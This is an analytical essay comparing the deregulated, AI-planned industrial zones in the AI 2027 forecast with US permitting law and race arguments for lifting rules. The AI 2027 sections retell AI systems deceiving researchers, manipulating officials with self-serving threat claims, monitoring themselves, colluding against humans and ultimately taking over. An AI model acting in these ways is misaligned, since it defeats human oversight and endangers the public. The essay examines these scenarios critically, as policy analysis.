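# Why AI scenario forecasts exempt AI-run industrial zones from regulation, and how US data center policy compares

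## Special economic zones, permits and the appeal to national security

A special economic zone is an area where a government applies different, usually lighter, economic rules than in the rest of the country. Governments have mostly used such zones to attract foreign factories. In some forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), a superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, directs the building of factories inside the zones. In these forecasts, the government drops its ordinary rules there because a rival country is doing the same.

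A well-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a date-by-date story of how AI might develop over a few years. In the ending where neither side slows down, the United States and China both speed a military buildup by setting up networks of zones where AI "acts as central planner and red tape is waived". This reflects what can be called the race argument, which holds that a country must lift its rules because a rival that lifts them first will gain a decisive advantage.

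That argument depends on four assumptions. Regulation, rather than a shortage of power or machine tools, must be what limits construction. The rival must really be willing to lift its own rules. A lead in factories must turn into a decisive advantage before the other side catches up. And faster approvals under the existing rules must not be enough. Scott Alexander, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, touches on the first assumption in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, where he names regulations and factory build times as bottlenecks that skeptics expect to slow automation.

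Since 2025 the US government has been speeding up permits for data centers and opening federal land to them, often citing a race, as the forecasts do. These measures cover data centers and their supply chain, and no AI directs the construction. How closely they resemble the zones in the forecasts depends on which rules they affect and how.

### What a scenario forecast is

A scenario forecast is a concrete story, with dates, of how the future might go, written so that others can judge how plausible it is. Kokotajlo and colleagues call theirs a best guess and say their goal was predictive accuracy. They say it is not a recommendation and that they do not endorse many of the choices their characters make. To write it, they ran about 25 tabletop exercises (games in which people play out a crisis) and took comments from more than 100 people. They drafted one period after another until they reached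 an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over.

The scenario is so detailed because vague claims about the future are hard to test, and specific dates make it easier to show where a forecast was wrong. But each added detail also makes the whole story less likely, even as it becomes easier to picture. It is far more probable that some government will one day ease some rules for AI-run industry than that two governments will do so in 2028 as the scenario describes.

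The forecasters built their account of 2025 and 2026 largely by extending existing trends, and they warn that everything after that, including the special economic zones, is much less grounded. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

Other groups write scenarios to test policies. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes five futures, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, so that policymakers can check whether a policy holds up in all of them. Readers don't need to believe any one of the five for the exercise to be useful. *AI 2027* makes a prediction, so readers can fairly ask whether governments would behave as it describes.

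### What a zone usually changes

UNCTAD's *Special Economic Zones* (2019), a chapter by the United Nations' trade and development body, sets out the most common definition of a special economic zone as an area with a clearly marked boundary, a distinct set of rules, and infrastructure support from the government. By that definition, UNCTAD counted nearly 5,400 zones in 147 economies.

The second part of UNCTAD's definition excludes ordinary industrial parks. Such a park has a boundary and may have a publicly funded road or power line, but its tenants are subject to the same laws as everyone else. A government that clears a site, supplies it with power and rents it to a factory owner has therefore not created a special economic zone, even if it calls the site one.

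Zones most often change customs duties and taxes. Most are separate customs territories, so firms can import parts and export products without paying tariffs, and most also offer tax breaks. Many also ease access to land, simplify permits and licenses, or loosen employment rules. UNCTAD finds that where zones have had laxer regulation than the country around them, the difference has mostly concerned labor, for example precarious contracts or the discouragement of unions.

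Shenzhen, in southern China, is the usual example of a special economic zone. The National People's Congress' *Regulations on Special Economic Zones in Guangdong Province* (1980) created zones in Shenzhen and two other cities. Firms there paid income tax at 15 percent and imported machinery and raw materials duty-free. The state kept ownership of the land but gave firms preferential terms on how long they could use it and what they paid. Employers could dismiss workers under the terms of their contracts. One provincial committee approved investments, registered firms and allotted land. Chinese law still applied wherever the regulations made no provision of their own, and employers had to keep workplaces safe and hygienic.

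Shenzhen and the zones in *AI 2027* both have lighter rules but are otherwise very different. The 1980 regulations let investors run their enterprises independently within an economy that the state otherwise planned. In the forecast, the planning happens inside the zone, where an AI instructs human workers in every detail of factory construction.

Governments have long created special economic zones because other governments were doing so. UNCTAD reports that more than 1,000 of the zones it counted were less than five years old, as countries competed for a limited pool of mobile investment. In the AI scenario forecasts, the rival is military rather than commercial. Zones have a mixed record of delivering the growth their founders hope for.

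### The American rules a large site can meet

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, is the rule that comes up most in American arguments about building. It requires federal agencies to review the environmental effects of their major actions before taking them. The Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) describes it as a procedural law, meaning that an agency has to study the harm a project would do but may then approve the project anyway.

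NEPA applies to federal agencies, so it affects a private builder only when an agency is involved, usually because the project needs a federal permit or receives federal money whose use the agency controls. A factory built on private land with private money can avoid NEPA entirely if it needs no federal permit.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires more study when the expected harm is greater. For a project with significant effects, the agency writes an environmental impact statement, which should generally take no more than two years and run to no more than 150 to 300 pages. If the effects look minor or are unknown, the agency first writes a shorter environmental assessment, with a limit of one year and 75 pages. Actions that normally have no significant effect can fall under a categorical exclusion, which requires neither document. The Congressional Research Service, in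 *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), cites an official estimate that exclusions make up over 95 percent of all NEPA analyses. Impact statements are therefore a small minority, but very large factories and power plants tend to need them.

Some of those projects fall under FAST-41, a coordination program named after Title 41 of a 2015 transportation law. It covers certain larger projects that are likely to need both an impact statement and at least one federal permit. A lead agency tracks each review and permit on a public website, the Permitting Dashboard, which shows the schedule. The agencies must study the same things as before.

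NEPA has also become lighter for projects outside special zones, which reduces the advantage a zone can offer by exempting projects from it. In May 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed what agencies must analyze and how closely judges may review their work, in a case that the Congressional Research Service discusses in *Deference Squared* (2025). The White House council that oversees the law withdrew its government-wide regulations and left agencies to write their own procedures. The withdrawal became final in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. The council's April 2026 guidance lets an agency use another agency's categorical exclusions without consulting the council again, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

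*Agencies Narrowed NEPA Requirements* (2026), from the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, notes many cases in which information from a NEPA review about a project's design or alternatives led an agency to decide differently.

Other laws can stop a project outright. Under the Clean Air Act, a builder needs a permit before starting construction on a large new source of pollution, and the gas turbines or diesel generators that power a data center can qualify. State agencies issue most of these permits. The Clean Water Act requires one permit, usually from the Army Corps of Engineers, to fill in wetlands, and another, usually from the state, to discharge wastewater. Under the Endangered Species Act, a federal agency must consult the federal wildlife services before funding or permitting a project that may affect a protected species, and must ensure that its decision is unlikely to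 jeopardize the species' survival. Because a Corps permit is a federal action, filling even a few acres of wetland can trigger both NEPA review and the species consultation.

State and local governments have their own approval requirements, which cover zoning, building permits, often water rights, and in many places new power lines. These still apply if a federal agency relaxes its own rules.

Federal labor laws also continue to apply when permits are sped up. They set a minimum wage and overtime pay, require employers to keep workplaces safe, and require them to pay the locally prevailing wage on federal construction contracts. Employers owe these duties every day the site is open, and the duties involve no review that a faster permit could shorten.

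### Waiving, exempting, speeding up, offering land

Politicians use "cutting red tape" for at least four different acts, and much of the confusion about zones comes from treating them as one.

A waiver is an official's decision that a rule does not apply in a case where it otherwise would. It often covers a named project or a limited time, and everyone else still has to comply. The official's power to grant it normally comes from a statute, and a waiver that goes beyond the statute can be challenged in court.

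Legislators or regulators create an exemption by writing a rule so that it never covers a certain place or kind of project. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of the Building Chips in America Act, under which certain subsidized microchip projects that began before 2025 are not "major federal actions", so NEPA does not apply to them. Shenzhen's tax rate was an exemption based on place.

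Deadlines and FAST-41 speed up a review by changing its timetable or paperwork, but the duty to review remains. Categorical exclusions are harder to classify. The Congressional Research Service says they are not exemptions from NEPA. This seems right for exclusions written by an agency, which has to find that the actions covered normally do no significant harm and typically checks whether a particular site is unusual. Congress need not make any such finding when it writes an exclusion into a statute, so a statutory exclusion for giant factories would in practice be an exemption.

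Offering public land gives a builder a large site from a single owner, and perhaps some protection from local zoning, but it doesn't change the rules themselves. Leasing federal land is a decision by a federal agency, so it can trigger NEPA review for a project that would have avoided it on private land.

Most cases can be sorted by asking whether the project still owes the duties it owed before. If it does, the government has sped up the process or moved the project without exempting it. *AI 2027* says "red tape is waived", which on its face means that the duties go away, but the story names no permit or labor law, so readers have to guess which ones it means. The test misses rules that stay in law but are poorly enforced. UNCTAD found that even in zones with no formal exemption from health and safety law, inspectors often enforced it weakly because governments did not want to disturb investors.

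### What a national-security claim changes

The race argument is a claim about national security, and such claims move decisions toward the executive, because presidents and defense departments hold powers and information that legislatures, governors and courts do not. A deadline set by an enemy shortens the debate, and secrecy keeps outsiders from getting the facts they would need to dispute the claim. The claim may well be true, but outsiders can rarely find out in time. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect something like this for advanced AI, with a small group of company leaders and officials making the pivotal decisions under little oversight. In their scenario, the AI uses the race with China as an excuse to win wider deployment.

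Oak Ridge, Tennessee, shows how fast the government can take land for national security. It was the first site that General Leslie Groves chose for the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build an atomic bomb. He approved the purchase of some 59,000 acres on September 19, 1942, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project, recorded in its history (1947) that the government filed to condemn the land under its war powers on October 6, that the court granted possession from the next day, and that the Army asked the first owners to leave on November 15. Some residents learned of it from notices nailed to their fence posts, according to the Tennessee Encyclopedia. In the account given in the Y-12 National Security Complex's *A brief overview of some historical details* (2013), Tennessee's governor, Prentice Cooper, heard only after the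 decision was final. A descendant says that Cooper accused the federal government of stealing the land.

The owners still had a right to payment, but the government took the land first, deposited its own estimate with the court, and argued about the price afterwards. On the 149 tracts that went to a jury, the awards were about 41 percent higher than the Army's original appraisals. A House subcommittee began looking into the owners' complaints in August 1943, ten months after the government took possession.

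Because officials told the public nothing, a rumor spread that the War Department was abusing its powers on behalf of a private company. The Manhattan District history concedes that releasing a few harmless facts at the start might have prevented some of this trouble, but adds that security had "clearly dictated a policy of complete secrecy".

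## AI 2027: both endings create zones to outbuild China

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published *AI 2027* on April 3, 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had left OpenAI the year before because he thought the company was acting recklessly. He wrote the scenario with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who turned the group's predictions into a story. Millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours.

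In May 2025, weeks after the scenario was published and well before the group added its note that November, Kokotajlo told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, that he now thought 2028 more likely than 2027. Both endings place the first special economic zones in 2028, so accepting his correction would probably move them to about 2029.

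The story follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. During 2027 OpenBrain automates its own research, and each of its AIs helps design the next. In the autumn, some of its researchers find signs that the newest one, Agent-4, is deceiving them. DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The race ending follows if the committee votes to continue, and the slowdown ending follows if it votes to stop.

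AI 2027's race ending was written first because it seemed most plausible to the five authors. They then went back to the same branching point and wrote the ending they thought most likely to leave humans in control. The zones appear in both endings, so AI 2027 implies that they do not depend on whether the AI is trustworthy. The endings are not independent forecasts, because the same five people wrote both and kept the rivalry with China in each.

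### The race ending

By November 2027 Agent-4 has designed a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4 by gathering power and resources and removing threats. OpenBrain's managers don't know about this goal. China's General Secretary fears that the United States could soon use such an AI to bring down his government, and Chinese researchers have also convinced him that the AIs themselves may be dangerous. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause development. Most of the American public wants to negotiate, but the President turns the offer down after OpenBrain's leaders ask him why he would stop while he is winning.

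Over the following months Agent-5 becomes an adviser to cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress, many of whom talk to it for hours a day. In 2028 it convinces the US military that China is using DeepCent's models to build drones, robots, hypersonic missiles and the means for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. It promises to deliver, within a few months, weapons that can resist all of these. Senior officers set aside their unease about taking humans out of military decisions and deploy Agent-5 throughout the armed forces and the defense industry. The Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing.

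Both countries then create networks of zones for new factories and laboratories to speed up their military buildups. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high salaries and company shares. Some of the new factories make consumer goods and some make weapons, but most make equipment for more factories. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month.

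In 2029 the US and China agree to end the arms buildup, which removes the original reason for the zones. As part of the deal, they replace their AIs with a single one called Consensus-1. It is supposed to want both nations to flourish, but the two AIs have designed it to serve themselves. The zones keep growing, and by late 2029 they are so overcrowded with robots and factories that governments open more around the world. *AI 2027* calls this "not a hard sell" because early investors are now trillionaires.

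By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the old and new zones and large parts of the ocean, and the only space left is where people live. The economy is growing too fast to avoid pollution. Consensus-1 still gets permission to expand, because so much money is at stake and the AIs have captured the governments and the media. For about three months it builds around the humans. In mid-2030 it kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

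### The slowdown ending

In the other branch, OpenBrain gives up Agent-4, goes back to a less capable design whose reasoning humans can read, and builds a new series of models, called Safer, from it. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result. But the US government has used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets a president direct private industry for national defense, to give OpenBrain five times as much computing power as DeepCent.

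China again wants both sides to slow down, and it considers going to war if they can't agree. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspection body, but neither government trusts the other to keep its word, and the talks fail. So in both endings China asks for a halt shortly before the zones exist, a preference that the race argument leaves out.

In February 2028 American leaders ask Safer-3, which is by then better than the top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, to help them choose a course. It gives them three strategies:

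- **Hold back.** The United States keeps its AIs confined while China puts its own to work in its economy and military, and China gains an overwhelming advantage.
- **Race.** The United States develops and deploys superintelligence aggressively until it can defeat China, perhaps without fighting. China may see this coming and start a war, possibly a nuclear one.
- **Make a deal.** Each side gets most of what it wants, with less risk of war and more time to adjust.

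The President consults his advisers and the oversight committee, then chooses to race. The story sums up his choice as "We win, they lose", which Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute in a footnote to the investor Marc Andreessen. DeepCent's AI makes similar arguments to the Chinese leadership, and both countries announce zones where AIs can build up a robot economy "without the usual red tape".

OpenBrain plans to start by converting car factories. The United States makes about a million cars a month, so AI 2027 estimates that converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by this point and can buy the factories with a fraction of a percent of its shares. Output should then reach a million robots a month by the middle of the year, counting autonomous vehicles and specialized assembly-line equipment as well as humanoid robots. AI 2027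 acknowledges that no country has ever converted its factories so quickly.

The zones are running by May and mostly produce robots and industrial machinery. The Pentagon gets first claim on the robots. Most go to factories and construction sites, but many are weapons, including drones and missiles. Meanwhile, most American voters want AI development to stop, and OpenBrain's net approval rating is around minus 20 percent. Neither ending shows Congress voting on the zones.

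In July DeepCent's AI secretly contacts Safer-4, the newest American model, and admits that it cares nothing for China. The two AIs agree to divide the resources of space, with the larger share going to Safer-4 because it and the United States are stronger. To enforce the bargain, they design a public peace treaty under which both countries will replace their chips with ones that can run only a treaty-abiding AI. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, but DeepCent's AI tells the Chinese leadership only about the public treaty. Both governments accept it, and the tension eases.

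The United States had its advantage in computing power before the zones existed, and the President could have sought a deal in February, before either country had built any, though the buildup arguably strengthened the American AI's bargaining position. As in the race ending, the rules do not return with peace. In October, with the treaty working, the number of robots and factories is still growing exponentially.

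### What it means for an AI to be the planner

In the zones, a single AI system decides what to make and whom to buy from, decisions that thousands of managers make in a market economy. In the slowdown ending, copies of the AI are on the phone with every supplier and potential supplier, tracking each part a factory needs or might need. The AI also watches every factory worker through a camera and explains how to install each piece of equipment. In the race ending, Agent-5 uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct workers, who need the help because its designs are generations ahead of anything they know.

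AI 2027 attributes most of the expected speed to this kind of management. Alexander explained why in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. SpaceX moves fast, he said, partly because Elon Musk personally presses workers about how quickly each part is going, so his time limits the company's speed. A superintelligence could assign a copy of itself to each of the 10,000 parts in a rocket's supply chain. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, describes a similar stage in which superintelligences coach unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone while robots are still scarce.

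This is an unusual kind of central planning, because investors still expect profits and workers still earn wages. Agent-5 formally needs permission for major decisions, but officials almost always accept its recommendations. Agent-5 also runs the system that is supposed to monitor it.

*AI 2027* introduces the AI planner and the waiver of red tape in the same clause, but a government could let an AI plan factories that still need every permit, or waive permits for zones run by people. Combining the AI planner with the waiver makes these zones hard to supervise, because regulators have lost their reason to inspect the sites and the human managers who might have refused an order no longer make the decisions.

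Kokotajlo does not seem to regard such zones as bad in themselves. In The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times column, Kevin Roose recounts asking him what life would be like in 2030. Kokotajlo said that if humans kept AI under control, most people might live much as they do now, while nearby "special economic zones" full of robot factories made everything they needed. If things went badly, he said, the sky might be full of pollution and the people might be dead.

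The authors recommend neither ending, but they think the committee's decision to slow down is better than its decision to race. Kokotajlo told Douthat that it would be "quite bad for humanity" if events went as the forecast describes. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by the same team, describes what they think should happen instead, including zones used to limit and monitor industry.

### Which rules the zones waive

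AI 2027 doesn't specify the "red tape" in its race ending, and its authors describe the exemption differently elsewhere. Kokotajlo told Douthat that the zones would have "zero red tape", while Alexander told Patel that governments would waive "most of the regulations". Alexander's post for Astral Codex Ten has the AIs building factories "without worrying about the normal human regulations". Waiving most regulations would leave some in place, and the authors don't say which.

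Kokotajlo and Lifland do not name a legal change in the footnotes to the two passages about zones. Those footnotes cover new weapons, trade between the zones and the rest of the economy, the speed of converting factories, and how OpenBrain pays for them. They come closest in a footnote to an earlier chapter, set before the zones exist, where they explain why AI companies want to stay on good terms with the White House. The White House can help "by cutting red tape", provide security, override state laws and perhaps slow down competitors. Overriding state laws would matter a great deal for American factories, since states issue many of the permits. But the footnote concerns AI companies in general, and Kokotajlo and Lifland do not connect it to the zones.

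Some of the rules can be guessed from the story. Environmental law is the most likely, because pollution is the only harm that AI 2027 explicitly attributes to the growth of the robot economy. The scenario also says that expansion into populated areas would have met resistance earlier had the AIs not captured the government. Land-use rules would also have to be lifted, at least by the time factories cover the prairies.

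It is less clear whether the zones are exempt from labor law. The workers come voluntarily and are highly paid, so a minimum wage would not affect them. In the slowdown ending, factories run around the clock with shifts of newly recruited workers, which is legal in most countries today. Constant camera surveillance might break some privacy rules. Safety rules would probably be the greatest obstacle, since inspectors would have to judge designs they could not understand. AI 2027 does not discuss these legal questions, and nothing in either ending indicates that a government has repealed a labor law.

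Outside the zones, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, still reviews new drugs in 2028. In the race ending, drugs move through it at record speed, though still "excruciatingly" slowly. In the slowdown ending, superintelligent AIs work for the agency and speed up its reviews. AI 2027 therefore depicts a government making a regulator faster while leaving its rules in place, but it doesn't explain why the same approach would fail for factory permits. The approach might even suit permits better, because a clinical trial has to wait for patients' bodies to respond, whereas much of the work on a permit is reading and writing, which an AI could do quickly. If so, the case for waiving permits is weaker, because superintelligent officials could process them in days.

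Alexander has written more than the others about where the zones would be. He told Patel that governments might choose places with few people, such as deserts, and bus in the workers. He compared this to the Second World War, when companies built bomber factories in remote places along with housing for the workers. An empty site would avoid many conflicts with neighbors, but much of the American desert is federal land, so a lease could trigger NEPA review.

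In his own post, Alexander concedes that the AIs might at first have to use existing car factories, "probably in Detroit or somewhere", with human workers in a normal city. He calls zones a good solution for the next stage, though he says small ones covering a few blocks of Detroit might help earlier. OpenBrain gets its first robots by converting car factories, which already have land, power and most of their permits, so a waiver would help them less than it would help a new plant in the desert.

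### The AI that makes the case gains from the zones

In the race ending, Agent-5 has a conflict of interest. The American military accepts a waiver of the rules because Agent-5 has convinced it that China is building dangerous weapons. Agent-5's goal is to gain power and resources for Agent-4, and the zones give it factories, robots and eventually an economy that can run without humans. It therefore had a motive to make this claim whether or not China was building the weapons.

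In the published text, the zones follow from the military buildup. But Alexander told Patel that in the scenario the AIs ask for the zones, and he expects them to be "chomping at the bit" to transform the economy. Agent-5 therefore supplies the threat, recommends the zones in response, and then runs them.

A careful government would try to check the claim, but this would be difficult in the story. Agent-5 is already the trusted adviser of most senior officials. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland list military projects that include a version of Agent-5 for military intelligence, which would process the data that close to a million people in the US intelligence community now handle. If the military accepted all of these projects, the AI that made the claim would also analyze the evidence for it.

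Looking at China directly wouldn't settle the question either. The Chinese AIs are urging their own leaders to build weapons and zones, so American satellites would soon photograph real factories. Each country's zones would then give the other a reason to keep its own. By 2029 both sides have weapons such as swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers, so a warning that was doubtful at first would have come true, partly because both sides acted on it.

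In the story, officials have little reason to be reassured when two rival AIs, trained in different countries, reach matching conclusions. DeepCent's AI works out what Agent-5 is doing, and the two agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Both want the rules lifted, and neither has any reason to expose the other's exaggerations.

AI 2027 says its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, rather than superhumanly persuasive. Governments already face this problem with defense companies, which have an interest in how serious a threat appears and may also know the most about the weapons involved. The usual remedy is to get a second opinion from someone who does not profit. In the race ending, nobody is left to give one, because the older AIs that monitor Agent-5 are either obsolete or working with it.

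In the slowdown ending, the US creates the zones even though its AI advisers, the Safer models, are honest with it. Safer-3 presents a deal as one of three options and warns that racing could lead to nuclear war, but the President himself chooses to race. DeepCent's model, which recommended China's policy, is deceptive. It seeks power and regards the Chinese population as an obstacle. American officials come to suspect this but can't convince the Chinese leadership.

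Alexander gives two reasons why governments would agree to all this. The first is competition, since he thinks a country that delayed full automation by more than a year or so while China went ahead would be committing "slow-motion national suicide". The second is that persuasion is a skill, and superintelligent AIs would be good enough at it to get most of what they wanted. Only competition would give a government a good reason to agree, but a government in the middle of such a race would find it hard to tell whether it was responding to competition or to the AIs' persuasion.

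Both countries could escape the problem by agreeing to stop. Such an agreement seems possible in the story, since China asks for a pause before any zone exists. Alexander told Patel that without an arms race, the superintelligent AIs would probably stay in their data centers until somebody gave them permission to act.

### Objections to the speed, and the replies

Most published criticism of this part of the scenario is about how quickly the factories could be built. Douthat, who has written about zoning in American politics, told Kokotajlo that a superintelligence would still need land and supply chains, which people would still control. He guessed that it would take five to ten years to go from designing robot plumbers to having many factories making them.

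Kokotajlo called this reasonable but expected things to go substantially faster. He asked Douthat to imagine superintelligent AIs telling a president that they could transform the economy in one year with his help, or in ten years without it "because of all the regulations", while China pressed ahead. He thought the president would be very sympathetic. This explains why a president might agree, but it doesn't show that the AIs' forecast would be correct. The president would be relying on a comparison made by the AIs, which wanted the waiver.

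Patel doubted that AIs could move so fast even with political support, because each technology depends on many others. A million superintelligences asked to cure cancer in the 1960s might first have needed to invent modern computer chips and the industry that makes them. He also pointed out that China's rapid growth relied on copying Western technology, while the AIs would have nobody to copy.

Alexander answered that there may be several ways to reach a goal, and that the AIs would look for the one with the fewest obstacles. Kokotajlo said that several companies already make humanoid robots and that car factories could be converted to make more. He was less confident about the more exotic inventions that would come afterwards, but he argued that the story needs only the ordinary robots, because the danger begins once the AIs can manage without humans.

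He then asked Patel how long it would take to reach that point if superintelligence arrived in early 2028 and the president already fully supported its deployment. Patel said perhaps 2040, and Kokotajlo summed up their disagreement as ten years versus one. He thought they shared a basic model, in which the AIs learn by building things and running experiments, and disagreed only about how much faster this would go with AIs in charge.

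In his post for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander admits that he is skeptical of the scenario's speed. He cites Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan, which was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government asked Ford to build it. AI 2027 assumes that superintelligence could do something similar in one year. Its footnotes put the conversion of factories at about five times the wartime pace, while Alexander gave Patel a figure of three times, if everything went right.

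Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, criticized the forecast as a whole, telling Roose that it did not seem to be grounded in scientific evidence. Roose was wary of predictions in which AI progress meets no major bottlenecks, though he thought the exercise worthwhile.

Ten years comes up in the interviews with both Douthat and Patel, but it means something different in each. In the case that Kokotajlo imagines the AIs making to a president, the work takes ten years with the regulations in place. Patel's ten years assumes that the president has already cleared the political obstacles, and the delay comes from the time it takes to build and learn. If Patel is right, a president who waived the rules because of the one-year forecast would still wait about a decade for the robot economy, without the rules in the meantime.

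## Does rivalry with China justify lifting the rules?

Several writers have made the race argument in essays and research notes rather than fiction. They agree that industrial capacity will matter enormously once AI can do most human work, but they disagree about who the rival is and how much of an obstacle regulation would be.

### Aschenbrenner's case for American clusters

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an influential version of this argument in 2024 as a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. One chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, projects the growth of clusters, the very large data centers where companies train AI. The computing power used in training was growing a little more than threefold a year. Aschenbrenner projected that if this trend continued, the largest cluster would need about 10 gigawatts by 2028, roughly what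 a small or medium American state uses, and about 100 gigawatts by 2030, more than a fifth of US electricity production.

He thought the United States could supply this from natural gas. A 100-gigawatt cluster would take about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in under a year. The power plants would cost about $100 billion, and builders can complete an efficient gas plant in about two years.

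He called the barriers to all this "entirely self-made" and blamed climate commitments, permitting, utility regulation, federal rules on transmission lines and NEPA review, which he said could stretch projects of a few years to a decade or more. If the country would not burn the gas, he wanted at least NEPA exemptions, a federal override of utility regulation and the use of federal powers to open up land. NEPA exemptions go further than faster permits because they remove the review requirement. He did not ask for changes to labor or workplace safety law.

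"Entirely self-made" is too strong even by his own account. He says the harder part would be building enough turbines, and a government can't solve a turbine shortage just by waiving rules. Also, some of the climate commitments he objects to are voluntary pledges by Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

The competitors he worries about in this chapter are Middle Eastern autocracies, which were offering AI companies electricity and money. He argued that if companies built there, a ruler could seize the data centers, or someone could steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) and perhaps ship them to China. He compared putting these data centers abroad to building and storing nuclear weapons abroad.

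This argument is mainly about location. A government could address much of it by forbidding companies to put their largest clusters in the Gulf, while keeping all its domestic rules. That might delay the clusters, so Aschenbrenner also needs to argue that speed matters, and he bases that claim on a race to build superintelligence.

### How fast factories could copy themselves

The zones in AI 2027 contain factories, and Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider how quickly an automated industry could grow. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a note for the research organization Forethought, they describe a loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect AI to direct human workers at first, which might bring a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output. Growth can compound when robots replace the workers.

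Davidson and Hadshar estimate the pace by comparing what factories produce in a year with what the factories are worth. American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the worth of their buildings and equipment, so a manufacturing sector that made only more of itself would double in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten that, and they settle on about one year. They also estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A $100,000 robot doing $240,000 of work a year would need five months, which they lengthen to about a year, mainly because someone has to build the new factories too.

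The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and at one point they give the initial doubling time as "a few years" instead of one year. That difference matters a great deal to the race argument.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gets a similar result by another method in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He starts from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and calculates how fast all of them could grow together if robots did the work and the output went into making more machines. He finds that they could double in size roughly every year, or take somewhat longer once he allows for construction delays. He assumes AI that can do the work humans do, but no superintelligence or new technology.

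Binder's figure applies to an economy that has already reorganized. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* he explains that the present American economy produces too many consumer goods and too little machinery and raw metal to reorganize at once. He expects overall production to take several years to double the first time, and electricity generation to take about four years. Binder acknowledges in *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1* that most economists forecast a few percentage points of growth at best.

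Davidson and Hadshar mention regulation only once, as one of several human factors that would affect how quickly AI-directed labor spreads. They expect rival states to compete for the military technology that cheap robot labor would make possible, and they warn that the leading country could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. They don't discuss which governments would allow the fastest growth.

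Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that authoritarian countries might expand faster, either because they can reinvest more of their output or because they are "more willing to ignore environmental regulations". If so, power would shift away from democracies. It also warns of a race to the bottom, in which careful countries lower their standards to keep up with reckless ones. The passage doesn't recommend that democracies drop their rules.

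Binder thinks regulation will slow automation but is unlikely to stop it. He argues that if one American state bans the robots, the factories will go to the state next door. If the United States holds back and China does not, China will end up with a vastly larger industrial base.

### What a delay costs

If a country's industrial capacity doubles every *d* years, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in *t* years. A rival that begins the same growth *s* years earlier is ahead by a factor of 2^(s/d), and that ratio stays the same as long as both countries keep doubling at the same pace.

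| Doubling time | Rival's lead after a six-month delay | Rival's lead after a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years (growth of about 3.5 percent a year) | 1.7% | 7% |
| 6 years (the last doubling of the world's robots) | 6% | 26% |
| 4 years (Binder's first doubling of electricity) | 9% | 41% |
| 2 years | 19% | 100% |
| 1 year | 41% | 300% |

In an ordinary economy, a government that spends six months reviewing its factories gives up a lead of under 2 percent, which a mild recession could outweigh. If industrial capacity doubles every year, the same six-month delay means giving up a lead of 41 percent, and a two-year delay leaves the rival with four times the capacity. So for industry in general, rivalry with China is a good argument for lifting the rules only if AI has already made growth very fast. It gives little reason to waive factory rules now in the hope of creating that growth.

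AI data centers are an exception, because they are already growing that fast. On Aschenbrenner's trend for training, the computing power of the largest cluster doubles about every seven months, so a six-month delay leaves a developer with less computing power by a factor of nearly 1.8. He expected total investment in AI computing to double about once a year. Delaying a data center can therefore matter today in a way that delaying a car factory doesn't, although data centers are only one part of the economy.

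The formula also assumes that the delay happens once, whereas some rules would slow every doubling. Binder's example is a country that gives up fossil fuels for solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants. He estimates that its doubling time would be closer to two years than one. If it were two years, the country would grow fourfold in four years, while a rival that doubled every year would grow sixteenfold, and the gap would keep widening.

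Permits could cause a one-time delay or a recurring one, depending on when builders can apply. If each new generation of factories had to wait six months for approval before construction began, the country would lose six months at every doubling. If builders could apply for the next generation's permits while building the current one, it would lose six months only once. Letting builders apply early might recover most of the lost time without removing any protection.

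Consumption may slow growth more than permits do. Binder calculates that an economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested half its output, compared with every 12 months if it reinvested everything. Over five years, it would grow eightfold in the first case and 32-fold in the second. A government willing to waive environmental laws to win the race would have an even stronger reason to hold down its citizens' living standards. Binder expects competing countries to reinvest most of what they make, and an authoritarian government could probably enforce this more easily.

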